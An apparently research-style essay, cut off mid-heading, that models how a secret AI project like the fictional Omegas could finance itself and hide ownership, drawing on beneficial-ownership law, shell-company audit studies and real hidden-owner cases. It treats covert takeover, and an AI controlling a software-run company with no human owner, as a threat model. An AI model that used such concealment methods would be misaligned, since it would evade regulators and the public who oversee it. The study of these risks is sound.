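Using an AI laboratory's own sales seems the most plausible way to pay for a secret project, since much of the activity is ordinary business and customers don't ask what else their payments support. The laboratory also avoids nearly all the difficulties of a front company because it already has a known name, a track record and investors.

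The laboratory still can't spend all its revenue on the secret project. Chips used to serve customers aren't available for research, and at a run rate of $65 billion, a large part of the income goes on serving those customers. If the laboratory took too much computing away from them, they would notice slower answers or worse models and might switch to a competitor. If a rival released a better model than the weaker one the laboratory was selling, the laboratory would have to release more of what it was hiding or find another source of money.

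The alternative usually discussed is trading. A laboratory could use its own AI to trade, or give a trading firm exclusive access to the AI in return for a share of the profits. A fund as successful as Renaissance's Medallion would make about $6.6 billion a year. That would pay for a small research group with a great deal of computing power, but *AI 2027* has OpenBrain spending $40 billion on computing in 2026, about six times as much. An AI far better than Renaissance's researchers might earn several times as much as Medallion, up to whatever limit the markets impose.

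A hedge fund would at least make a convincing cover, because people expect it to hire mathematicians, buy fast computers and keep its methods secret. In a similar but open case, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips before most people outside China had heard of either company. DeepSeek then became famous for the models it published.

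## Can the owner of many companies stay hidden from banks and regulators?

Unlike a laboratory that sells AI under its own name, Anna needs to hide that she owns her companies. As they grow, more people have a reason to ask about her. When Kite Games opens its first bank account, only the bank and the company register ask who is behind it. Once Kite employs hundreds of people and buys a competitor, auditors, tax inspectors and merger authorities ask too.

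Few banks and regulators routinely search for hidden owners. They ask the company who owns it at a fixed point and file the answer, so whether they discover a hidden owner depends largely on whether the answer is true and whether anyone reads it later.

### Who asks, and when

| Who asks | When | What they want to know | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | When a company starts or changes hands | Directors, often shareholders, and in many countries the beneficial owner | Depends on the country |
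| Bank | At account opening and in later reviews | The people who own or control the customer | No |
| Tax authority | At registration and in yearly returns | Who is responsible for the company, and its dealings with related firms | No |
| Auditor | Every year, if the company is large enough to need an audit | Who controls the company, and which firms are related to it | Partly, in published accounts |
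| Merger authority | Before a large purchase | The buyer's ultimate parent | Sometimes |
| Foreign-investment reviewer | Before some purchases in sensitive industries | Who controls the buyer | Rarely |
| Securities regulator | When a holding in a listed company passes a threshold, usually 5% | Who controls the votes | Yes |

These rules generally cover people who control a company as well as people who own its shares, so under most of them Harbour Holdings has to name Anna, even though Berg is the registered shareholder.

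The rule for listed companies has the strictest deadline. An American investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has five business days to file a public report. Holdings under the same control add up, so if Kite and Northlight each bought 3% of the same company, Anna would have to report 6%. But the regulator learns this only if she files the report or somebody else works out that the same person controls Kite and Northlight.

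American merger authorities must receive advance notice of most purchases above about $134 million, and the buyer has to identify its ultimate parent. In Britain, buyers need government approval for certain purchases in sensitive fields such as AI, even if they are British. Neither rule covers a company that the project founds itself and expands without buying anything, which is how the Omegas get most of theirs. (They also buy news channels, and broadcasters have ownership rules of their own.)

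Auditors and tax inspectors care about owners because related companies can charge each other artificial prices. If Northlight rents computers to Kite for almost nothing, Kite's profit is misleading. If the two firms are in different countries, one government may also lose tax. International accounting standards therefore require a company to name whoever ultimately controls it. The American tax office asks new companies to name a "responsible party", a person who really controls the company, and doesn't accept a nominee. But Northlight's auditor sees only part of the group, and so does each country's tax office.

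### The law in late 2026

FATF can't make law, but nearly every country has promised to follow its standards, and it can blacklist those that don't. Its Recommendation 24, which covers companies, requires countries to give the competent authorities access to "adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on the true owners of companies", as FATF's *Beneficial Ownership* explains. In 2022, FATF tightened the recommendation to require either an official register of beneficial owners or an equally effective mechanism. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* says that countries won't be assessed on the new version until the next round of reviews. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for transparency, calls the revision encouraging if countries implement it properly.

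The United States has since stopped requiring most companies to report their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required a large share of American companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Supporters said this would help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

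The exemption depends on where the company was formed, so an American company with a foreign owner has nothing to report to FinCEN either. FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about Americans. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relieving millions of law-abiding small businesses without compromising national security. If Kite Games were an American company, an investigator could no longer look up its owner in a federal database and would have to ask its bank or get a court order.

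Since 2018, an American rule has required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that becomes a customer, plus one person who runs it.

In the European Union, most of the conflict has been about who may see the registers. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it interfered too seriously with privacy and the protection of personal data. The court accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups can have a legitimate interest in the information, and new EU rules give them a right of access. A 2024 EU regulation, due to apply from July 2027, will set common rules on who counts as a beneficial owner, starting at 25% of the shares or votes. It also requires nominees to disclose whom they act for. Officials and banks should therefore learn more about someone like Anna, but her customers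 will usually be unable to look her up.

Britain kept its register open to everyone, but for years nobody checked the entries. The people on it included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). Identity checks became compulsory for new directors on 18 November 2025. Companies House (2025), which runs the register, gave existing directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, a twelve-month transition period.

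By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed their identity, according to official figures reported by Geary (2026) in *Millions of directors still unverified*. The deadline was 17 November, and acting as a director without verification is an offence, according to Linklaters' *Compulsory identity verification rollout to begin on 18 November 2025*. A related reform will require agents who file documents for companies to register, but Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* says it won't start before November 2026.

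The checks would get rid of Mr XXXXXX, but Berg would pass them, since he is a real person with a real passport. They don't show whether he works for somebody else, but they do make his other companies easier to find, because everyone who passes gets a personal code. Herrington Carmichael's *Identity Verification at Companies House* explains that Companies House can use this code to link all the companies where one person is a director or owner. Previously, the same director could appear under several names. An official who wondered about Berg would now see all his British companies, and might ask why one man runs both a games studio and a data centre.

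### Asking for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow these rules. In 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 such firms, which they had found through Google searches for every country. They wrote as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. To follow FATF's rules, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a photo identity document, usually a passport.

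The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, with certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, with uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, with no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms' replies offered a company without asking for any identification, and in the second about a quarter did. Findley and colleagues use these results to calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count fell from 11 to 10. They consider the difference too small to put much weight on, especially since the two rounds used different lists of firms, but the results show no sign of improvement after ten years of new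 rules.

Tax havens were stricter than their reputation suggests. Getting one offer of an anonymous company took more than 25 approaches there, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the founders of FATF. Among firms that replied, those in the United States had the worst record, with 274 of 660 replies (42%) offering a company without requiring identification. But 78% of the emails to American firms got no reply, so only 9% of all emails sent there led to an anonymous offer, about the same as in the whole sample.

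The customer's apparent identity made only a modest difference to how firms responded. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman gives results from the first experiment for different versions of the email. Outside the United States, a customer from an unremarkable rich country got an anonymous offer 8.7% of the time. The figure was 9.0% if the email mentioned FATF's identification rule, 8.9% for a customer from a corrupt country who worked in government procurement, and 5.4% for a customer who fitted the profile of a terrorist financier. But the apparent terrorist financier also got fewer requests for certified documents (15.3% instead of 18.9%), because more firms didn't answer. An offer to pay extra for confidentiality also reduced both anonymous offers and proper checks.

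In the United States, offers to set up an anonymous company fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the email mentioned the tax office. Zimmerman counts this as better compliance, but only 2 of the 553 emails that mentioned the tax office led to a request for certified documents, compared with 3 of 829 ordinary emails. Mentioning the tax office seems to have scared firms away from the customer without making them more likely to check customers. Allred, Findley and colleagues studied 1,639 firms in 176 countries for *Anonymous shell companies* and found that firms in tax havens did respond to reminders of international law.

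The experiment measured what firms promised by email, and some of them might have asked for a passport before finishing the paperwork. Anna would also need a bank, because Kite has to receive money from customers and pay its staff.

### Asking for a bank account

For their second experiment, the researchers set up real companies in places with very different reputations. Australia and New Zealand were the harmless cases, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles the tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh the corruption risks, and Pakistan the terrorism risk. They also set up companies in Britain and the United States. Assistants wrote on the companies' behalf to about 5,000 banks, including the headquarters of every bank in the SWIFT network for international payments. Each bank received three emails several months apart. About 7,000 firms that arrange accounts for clients received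 similar requests.

In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) report 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails to banks, a rate of 22.7%. Caution probably doesn't explain most of the silence, because about 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless test question before the experiment began. The researchers tried phoning 95 of those banks and couldn't reach most of them.

Most of the differences between the companies had little effect on how banks responded, even though FATF expects banks to take a "risk-based approach", with more checks on riskier customers. The 116 scholars whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had thought banks would do so. Only the Pakistani companies and the emails that insisted on secrecy clearly led to more refusals, and the banks that still made these customers an offer were no more careful than usual. A company from a tax haven was slightly less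 likely to get a proper request for its owner's documents than one from Australia or New Zealand. Banks also responded alike whether the emails mentioned business worth $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years.

The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), suggests that banks follow habits and standard procedures instead of assessing each customer individually. This would explain why they ignored rewards as well as risks, which a profit-seeking bank wouldn't do.

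The most important result for Anna is that about a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents didn't specify that they had to be the owner's, and explicitly or implicitly accepted those of the company's representative. Findley and colleagues point out that even the most thorough check is useless if the bank checks a nominee. It is hard to give a single figure for how many banks would have opened an account without identifying the owner. For the company and bank requests of 2020 and 2021 together, the 2022 paper gives 4% of all emails in its text and 7.3% in a table.

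Better judgement of risk might not help much with a secret AI project. Kite is a games company with real products, paying customers and no connection to terrorism or corrupt officials, so a bank that perfectly followed the risk-based approach would still classify it as low-risk and give it the lighter checks. The experiment also covers only the opening of an account. A bank that asked few questions of a company with $30 million in business over five years might ask many more if the company's deposits reached $100 million a day, as those of the Omegas' film company did.

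### How much dirty money gets caught

The best-known estimate of how much laundered money authorities intercept comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In 2011, it estimated that criminals launder about $1.6 trillion a year through the financial system and that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%, or roughly $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated higher rates for the EU between 2010 and 2014, with authorities freezing 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscating 1.1%.

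The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten, partly because they cover different places and count differently. Both also divide a fairly reliable number by a guess, since nobody can count money that criminals have successfully hidden. The police may know exactly who owns a foreign account and still fail to get the money, so a low seizure rate doesn't mean that nobody noticed the crime. The estimates also leave out crimes that people decided against because they saw no safe way to use the proceeds.

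These estimates are an even weaker guide to the risk for one owner. If the authorities catch 0.2% of the money, a person who moves money once may have a small chance of being caught, but someone who does it every week for years takes that chance hundreds of times. Still, even if the authorities caught several times the higher estimate, they would miss most criminal money, so there is little reason to think the system reliably finds people who hide.

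### Clean money and many filings

The usual checks for dirty money would find nothing wrong with Kite's income. Banks look for deposits that a customer's business can't explain, such as millions from a small café, and must report their suspicions. Kite can explain all of its deposits because players paid for games. If it also pays its taxes, the tax office has little reason to investigate, and there is no victim to complain to the police.

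But a trading company leaves far more records than a shell company. Kite files accounts and tax returns, registers employees, signs leases, buys insurance and may apply for patents. It must do this for years, whereas a launderer can abandon a shell company after a few months. If each filing had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading an official to the real owner, and each company made 25 filings a year, the yearly chance of discovery would be about 0.25% for one company and 63% for 400, assuming the chances are independent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the owner of many companies can be much easier to find than the owner of one.

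Clean money also doesn't make the group's secrecy lawful. Lying to a bank in writing about who controls a company can be fraud, even where nominees are legal. The Omegas break the law on their first evening, when they use accounts in the names of invented people. To stay within the law, Anna would have to give her name to Kite's and Northlight's banks and to any register that asks for beneficial owners. She could then hide her ownership only from the public, and only where the register is closed or nobody checks it.

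Anna would then be on record but ignored, which is very different from appearing in no record. If her passport is on file at eleven banks, no single bank may realise how much she controls, because banks generally can't see each other's customers. David Lewis, a former executive secretary of FATF, complained that checks on customers too often become "a tick-box process", in which people collect documents because they have to. But a recorded owner can be exposed within days once an investigator suspects a connection, because with a few court orders to banks the investigator would find the same name eleven times. If the files contained only nominees' names, the investigator would have to persuade a nominee to talk, or trace payments and messages back to Anna.

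Missing or false ownership records and officials who never compare the records they have are separate problems that need different remedies. Britain's identity checks and the EU's rule on nominees should put more owners on record, or at least expose people who lie, but they do little about the second problem. The American deletion does the opposite of these measures by removing from a federal database the names of people who had already reported themselves.

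### A company with no people in it

Nearly all these rules assume that a human being is at the end of the chain. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an American company could operate without one. He got the idea partly from how much organisations already do automatically. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he mentions a colleague who doesn't know his own salary and was due a rise through a bulk computerised process. Perhaps no human knew the exact amount, but the rise was still legally binding.

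Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, generalises from this kind of case. Courts will enforce an agreement whose effect depends on what a computer program does. The limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write their own rules in an operating agreement. Bayern argues that such an agreement could put a program in charge and that the company could then continue with no members. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, adds that this works under existing law and doesn't depend on how intelligent the software is. By this argument, either a simple script or Prometheus could legally run a company.

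Other lawyers disagree about whether it would work. Many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the LLC's agreement can get around these provisions, but Matthew Scherer argued in a 2018 law review article that Bayern misreads the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the idea the same year but found it alarming, because a company run by an algorithm has nobody to imprison and might be especially effective at committing crimes.

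Bayern (2019) answers that a human member may make little practical difference. A contract might bar the member from ever changing the agreement, or the company might have thousands of members who can act only unanimously and therefore never act. He adds that courts usually apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive jurisdiction could be enough for software-run companies to operate elsewhere. He thinks preventing this would take a fundamental overhaul of business law.

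Bayern is probably right that a powerless member has no influence on what the company does. But that member still has a name and an address, and a court can order them to answer questions. If a company has no members, investigators would have to look for whoever set it up, pays for its servers or maintains its software.

A company without people would also have trouble with the bank. FATF's rules require banks that can't find a company's owner to identify a senior manager instead, and a company run entirely by software has neither. Some banks in the experiment might have accepted a human representative's passport, but then there would be a person to question. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director.

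The arrangement offers little to a human group like the Omegas, because Anna would still be in control if she could change the program. It matters more for an AI acting for itself. Only a natural person counts as a beneficial owner, so a company controlled by an AI might truthfully report that it has none, though the missing name could prompt questions.

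## What happened when real buyers and owners hid behind companies?

A hidden owner has to get past more than banks and company registrars. Once the company starts buying land, selling machines or ordering chips, sellers, neighbours, customers and reporters also wonder who is behind it. In the five cases below, the secret lasted from about a year to almost half a century.

### Disney's land in Florida

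In November 1963, Walt Disney flew over central Florida and chose it for his second theme park. He wanted 5,000 to 10,000 acres and kept the plan secret because he expected land prices to rise sharply if word got out, according to Florida Memory's *When Disney Came to Florida* (2014), a state archive page.

Vagnini's *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida* follows Bob Foster, the company lawyer in charge of the buying. Officially, seven people inside Disney knew about "Project X". Foster called himself Bob Price, after his middle name, and worked through a Miami law firm. One of the firm's lawyers, Paul Helliwell, took out options on the larger tracts in his own name. This set off so many rumours that Disney created a group of corporations to hold the land instead. One, Ayefour, was apparently named as a pun on Interstate 4, which crosses the site. Florida Memory counts nine of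 these companies and calls them fronts, but they did little except hold land, so they were closer to shell companies.

Foster was ready to start in April 1964 and expected to finish in six months. The rumours began around October, when he would have been done. That month, state senator Irlo Bronson confirmed that he had sold some land, and was among the first to point out that most of the buyers represented dummy corporations, as the Orlando Sentinel (1965) later recalled. But Walt Disney also wanted 2,500 acres in an area that a mail-order business had sold off in five-acre lots half a century earlier. Foster spent another year tracking down the owners, many of whom had never seen their land.

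By mid-1965, outsiders knew almost everything about the land purchases except the buyer's name. The buyer's estate agents gave the Sentinel a breakdown of 47 transactions, which covered about 30,000 acres and totalled over $5 million. In May, the Miami Herald reported that a local law firm had arranged one of the biggest land deals in years. Guesses about the use of the land included an atomic energy laboratory and "Disneyland East", according to the Miami Herald's *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World*. Others suspected that the buyer was Ford, Boeing or Howard Hughes.

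The secret came out because Disney's publicity department invited a reporter from Orlando to Disneyland. Emily Bavar of the Sentinel asked Walt Disney whether he was the buyer. *Emily Bavar Spills the Beans* (Sampson, 2006) reprints her column of 21 October 1965, in which he neither confirmed nor denied it. But he knew Florida's tourist figures, and after listing reasons why a park there would fail, he explained how to overcome them. Years later, Bavar remembered that he had said no, and added, "He was not a good liar." Her column also mentioned newly recorded land purchases made with money from Anaheim, the home of Disneyland. The Sentinel named Disney in a headline on 24 October, and the governor confirmed it the next day.

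Disney had bought more than 27,440 acres at an average of $180 an acre, close to the ordinary price at the time, which Sampson gives as $185. Soon after the announcement, a nearby acre sold for $131,000, according to The Walt Disney Company.

### Flannery Associates in California

In 2018, Flannery Associates began buying land for a whole city in Solano County, northeast of San Francisco, all under one company name. By May 2023 it had bought or agreed to buy about 140 properties for over $800 million, according to its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against some of the landowners. The magazine Bay Nature puts the eventual total at 68,000 acres, more than a tenth of the county, for almost $1 billion.

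Flannery hid its investors' names, but this didn't keep prices down as secrecy had for Disney. Flannery says in the complaint that it paid multiples of the market value for all but its first few purchases, and that no other buyer offered even a fraction as much. In December 2019, a bank director sold it about 2,500 acres for $20.9 million, about $8,400 an acre. Flannery later offered more than $15,000 an acre to some of the remaining owners, many of whom had recently paid between $470 and $2,800.

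The landowners could see that somebody wanted every ranch in the area, even if they didn't know who. One of them proposed by text message that the remaining owners agree on what they wanted for their land, and three days later, in July 2022, another emailed a third a map of Flannery's holdings. Flannery obtained these messages through a separate lawsuit and sued the owners for at least $510 million, alleging that they had been fixing prices since 2018. A judge allowed the case to proceed in March 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of California Denies Motion To Dismiss Case* (2024), and Flannery later settled it.

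Officials worried more about the location, because Flannery owned most of the land around Travis Air Force Base. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reports that residents and politicians speculated for years that foreign investors were planning to spy on the base. According to California Local, the Air Force and the US Treasury investigated, but the owners' names remained secret.

Later that month, the New York Times linked more than 100 of the purchases to Jan Sramek, a former Goldman Sachs trader (Fortune, 2023). The newspaper also named several of his investors, including Michael Moritz, Laurene Powell Jobs and Reid Hoffman. It had seen a 2017 note in which Moritz described the plan to a potential investor. Anyone who raises money from outsiders has to describe the project to people who may decline to invest and can still keep any written description.

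### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement to run it together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They paid $5.75 million for the company and hid their ownership behind other companies in Liechtenstein. From then on they controlled its hiring, machine design and sales (Daily Sabah, 2020). The machines had deliberate weaknesses that let the two agencies read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, and the sales brought in millions of dollars.

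Crypto AG fits the definition of a front company better than any of Disney's corporations, because it was a well-known firm with real engineers and products. Even its managers supposedly didn't know who owned it.

Outsiders suspected the machines long before anyone could prove who owned Crypto AG. The Soviet Union and China never trusted them. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, as a suspected spy and held him for about nine months. In 1995, the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. The BND, apparently nervous about exposure, withdrew in the 1990s, but the CIA bought its shares and carried on for more than two decades.

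The proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on the CIA's and the BND's internal histories of the operation. The title of Miller (2020), *The intelligence coup of the century*, comes from the CIA's own assessment of its work. The shareholders had liquidated the company in 2018, and Liechtenstein's laws still protect their identities, according to the Daily Herald. The internal histories allowed newspapers to identify the owners, who are still not named in the official records.

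### Data centres under code names

Companies that plan data centres often negotiate through a shell company and ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, or NDA. The secrecy can get them better deals on land and subsidies, or let them play one town off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026).

In December 2023, the development agency of Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, a company nobody there had heard of. The NDA mentioned only a "project". Balloonist was acting for Meta, which by January 2026 was building a data centre on the site, according to PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals*. In Rosemount, Minnesota, Meta worked through Jimnist LLC, and officials spoke of "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year. The city approved the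 plans without saying publicly that they were for a data centre. One Meta representative emailed a university under the name "Ken Confidential", Government Technology reports.

Many more people know these secrets than knew Disney's. For a $3.6 billion campus in Louisiana, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Not everyone agrees to sign. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a Kentucky farmer who turned down $10 million from an unnamed "Fortune 100 company", whose representative wouldn't give his own name.

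Hidden buyers' names come to light in several ways. Records requests made the Louisiana agreements public. Residents of Calvert County, Maryland, learned of a planned data centre when Amazon advertised a job there, according to The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*. Quartz (2026) reports that in Arkansas, two Delaware companies later found to be working for Google had the same manager. His name could have linked the two projects, as Berg's could link Anna's companies.

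### AI chips bought for someone else

American law restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, so the hidden party in these cases is usually the final customer. Most of what follows is allegation, because few of the cases have reached a verdict.

Prosecutors say four people bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never did any real-estate business, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025 (Fox Business, *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*). In a larger case, a Houston man and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips (Axios, *DOJ*, 2025).

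Earthmade Computer, a Californian firm that sold servers, had a much more natural reason to buy chips. Its owner, Greg Lui, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of hardware to China in 2023 and 2024 while telling manufacturers that the customers were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment. Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

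The largest case involves three men linked to the server maker Super Micro and $2.5 billion in sales, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. One of the three, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

Prosecutors in these cases rely heavily on orders, bank records and emails, but they don't usually explain in the indictment what prompted the investigation. The public also tends to learn only who the intermediaries were. Lui's name is public, for example, while his customers appear mostly as "buyers in China", though prosecutors say they included the Chinese government.

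### What gave the owners away

| Case and aim | Size | Companies and insiders | Time hidden | Noticed first | What revealed the owner | From notice to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney: a theme park | 27,440 acres, about $5 million | Nine companies, seven official insiders, outside agents | 18 months | Many large land sales | A reporter's interview, land records | About a year |
| Flannery: a new city | 68,000 acres, almost $1 billion | One main buyer, its founder, investors and lawyers | About five years | High prices, land near an air base | A press investigation | Years, perhaps nearly all five |
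| Crypto AG: reading governments' messages | $5.75 million purchase, over 120 client countries | One working firm, several owners on paper, two agencies | Almost 50 years | Doubts about the machines | The agencies' internal histories | 25 years or more |
| Data centres: cheaper land, subsidies | Often $1 billion or more each | One or two companies per site, officials under NDAs | One to two years | Land offers, rezoning, NDAs | Records requests, reporters, a job advert | Up to about two years |
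| AI chips: avoiding export controls | Up to $2.5 billion in sales | One or more intermediaries, a few people charged per case | Two years or so before charges | Rarely disclosed | Orders, bank records and emails, which exposed the intermediaries | Unknown |

The evidence that drew attention to a buyer rarely revealed who it was. In both land cases, people noticed the purchases themselves. Flannery attracted its neighbours' attention by buying a tenth of a county and paying high prices, but their map of its land didn't show who was behind the company. In the Disney case, the buyer's critics and admirers had a nearly complete list of its purchases for about five months and still argued about whether it was Boeing.

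The name usually came from someone who knew it, or from something they had written. Walt Disney unintentionally revealed his role in conversation, Moritz wrote to an investor, and the intelligence services recorded their own history. Ordinary paperwork helped too. Osceola County land records supported Bavar's guess, though they might have meant little to a reporter who wasn't already thinking of Disney.

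Ownership registers did very little to reveal who was behind these companies. No register existed for Disney's companies in 1965, Delaware didn't publish Flannery's owners, and Liechtenstein still hasn't published Crypto AG's. Better disclosure law might have exposed Flannery's owners years earlier, but it would hardly have hindered the CIA in the Crypto AG case.

For a secret AI project, the time between people noticing a front company and learning who is behind it matters more than the total time the project stays hidden, because suspicious people can act before they know. Landowners raised their prices for Flannery, and a congressman campaigned against it, before they knew who its investors were. The Soviet Union avoided Crypto AG's machines without proof. But most of Crypto AG's customers kept buying, and most of the Solano landowners sold to Flannery.

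### Did exposure undo the gains?

Disney was identified as the buyer three weeks before its planned announcement on 15 November, when it already had most of its land. In 1967, knowing who the buyer was, the state rewarded the company with a special district that had considerable independence over taxes and land use.

Flannery kept its land too, but it can't build a city without permission. Its parent company, California Forever, withdrew a 2024 ballot measure to rezone 17,500 acres after strong opposition. It now hopes that a small town, Suisun City, will annex part of the land and grow to ten times its size, according to CBS News' *Suisun City, California Forever announce deal for first phase*. Opponents have started recall petitions against town council members. CalMatters' *Surprise Solano County vote kills California Forever’s shipyard bill for this year* (2026) reports that the county's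 supervisors voted in August 2026 against a plan to speed up a shipyard on the land. It is hard to know how much of this resistance comes from the years of secrecy, because a city of up to 400,000 people on farmland would have had opponents anyway.

Crypto AG was exposed two years after it closed, too late to protect the messages that the CIA had read. The Swiss government ordered an inquiry, according to The Guardian (2020).

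For the data centres, the outcome depended on how far each project had got. The Louisiana campus stayed secret until it was too late to stop construction. James reports for Tom's Hardware that the village of DeForest, Wisconsin, blocked a $12 billion project in January 2026.

The chip purchases come closest to being reversed, because the buying itself was allegedly a crime. Investigators in the Hao Global case seized more than $50 million worth of chips, and Lui could spend about 20 years in prison. But American authorities can't seize hardware that has already reached China.

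A hidden owner who has finished buying can therefore keep a great deal after being exposed. Exposure is much more dangerous for one who still needs permits, customers or votes. A project like the Omegas' needs all three for years, so early exposure could harm it far more than it harmed Disney.

### The cases that nobody has exposed

Crypto AG hid its owners for almost 50 years, the longest of these cases, but this became public only in February 2020. Until then, there were only rumours that its machines were rigged. A list made a month earlier would have included only Disney, suggesting that companies can hide an owner for about 18 months. Flannery was still buying ranches for unknown backers, and the data-centre and chip cases hadn't happened yet.

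The list contains only secrets that came out. It leaves out owners who are still hidden and those who finished without anyone noticing, so it might make such secrets seem shorter-lived than they are.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 100 hidden owners start on the same day and each faces a constant risk of exposure of 5% a year. Their secrets will last 20 years on average. But after ten years, only about 39 of them have come out, and those lasted an average of just 4.6 years. (For a yearly risk λ and a waiting time of T years, the average among the exposed cases is 1/λ − T·e^(−λT)/(1 − e^(−λT)).)

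If the risk of exposure is only 1% a year, the true average life of a secret rises to 100 years, but those exposed within the first ten years still last only 4.9 years on average. An observer who sees only exposed cases could hardly tell a world where secrets last an average of 20 years from one where they last 100. Counting the exposed cases would help, because about 39 owners are exposed in the first world and fewer than 10 in the second, but only if the observer knew that there were 100 owners to begin with.

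Quick failures are also missing, which biases the record in the opposite direction. A buyer whose name gets out in the first week seldom becomes a famous story, and Crypto AG is well known partly because its owners stayed hidden for so long. Some secrets ended because the owner no longer needed them, and Disney might have stayed hidden longer if it had wanted to.

Some owners can stay hidden for years while people are actively looking for them, as Flannery's did. But these five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't be used to estimate how long owners typically stay hidden or how likely they are to be exposed.

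### How close this comes to the Omega Team

All five cases are much narrower than covert conversion. Disney wanted one piece of land, and a data-centre developer needs secrecy only until it has a site and its permits. Existing businesses funded both, and wealthy investors funded Flannery. The Omegas have to earn their money through the companies they are hiding and keep the secret until nobody can stop them.

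Crypto AG is the closest match. Its customers and most of its staff didn't know who owned it, it made money, and its owners used it for a purpose its customers would have hated. It also shows that a front company can survive a fairly accurate newspaper report that can't prove who owns it. But it was one firm in a small, secretive industry, and its owners were intelligence services with protections that a private group would lack: trained staff, government money and the power to classify their files.

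Spreading out their purchases could help the Omegas avoid detection. The ranchers of Solano County could map Flannery's purchases because they were all next to each other. With purchases as far apart as a battery firm in South Korea and a film studio in Manhattan, no seller would see more than one, and a local reporter like Bavar would have no list of 47 transactions to start from.

It would also give the group far more to hide. Disney needed nine companies and one lawyer to buy land in two counties, and the lawyer's Miami colleague set off rumours because his name kept appearing. If the group used the same few people to sign for hundreds of companies, their names could reveal the connection, but using different people each time would mean that many more of them could make Walt Disney's mistake.

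## Could a hidden owner of news media change public opinion?

Unlike Disney and Flannery, the Omegas also want votes. Their plan to win them works only if they can hide their ownership of the channels, change the coverage, and thereby change how people vote. Researchers have good evidence on how owners affect coverage and some on how coverage affects votes, but nearly all of it comes from channels whose owners were publicly known. The effects of secretly funded media are much less clear.

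### The CIA's magazines

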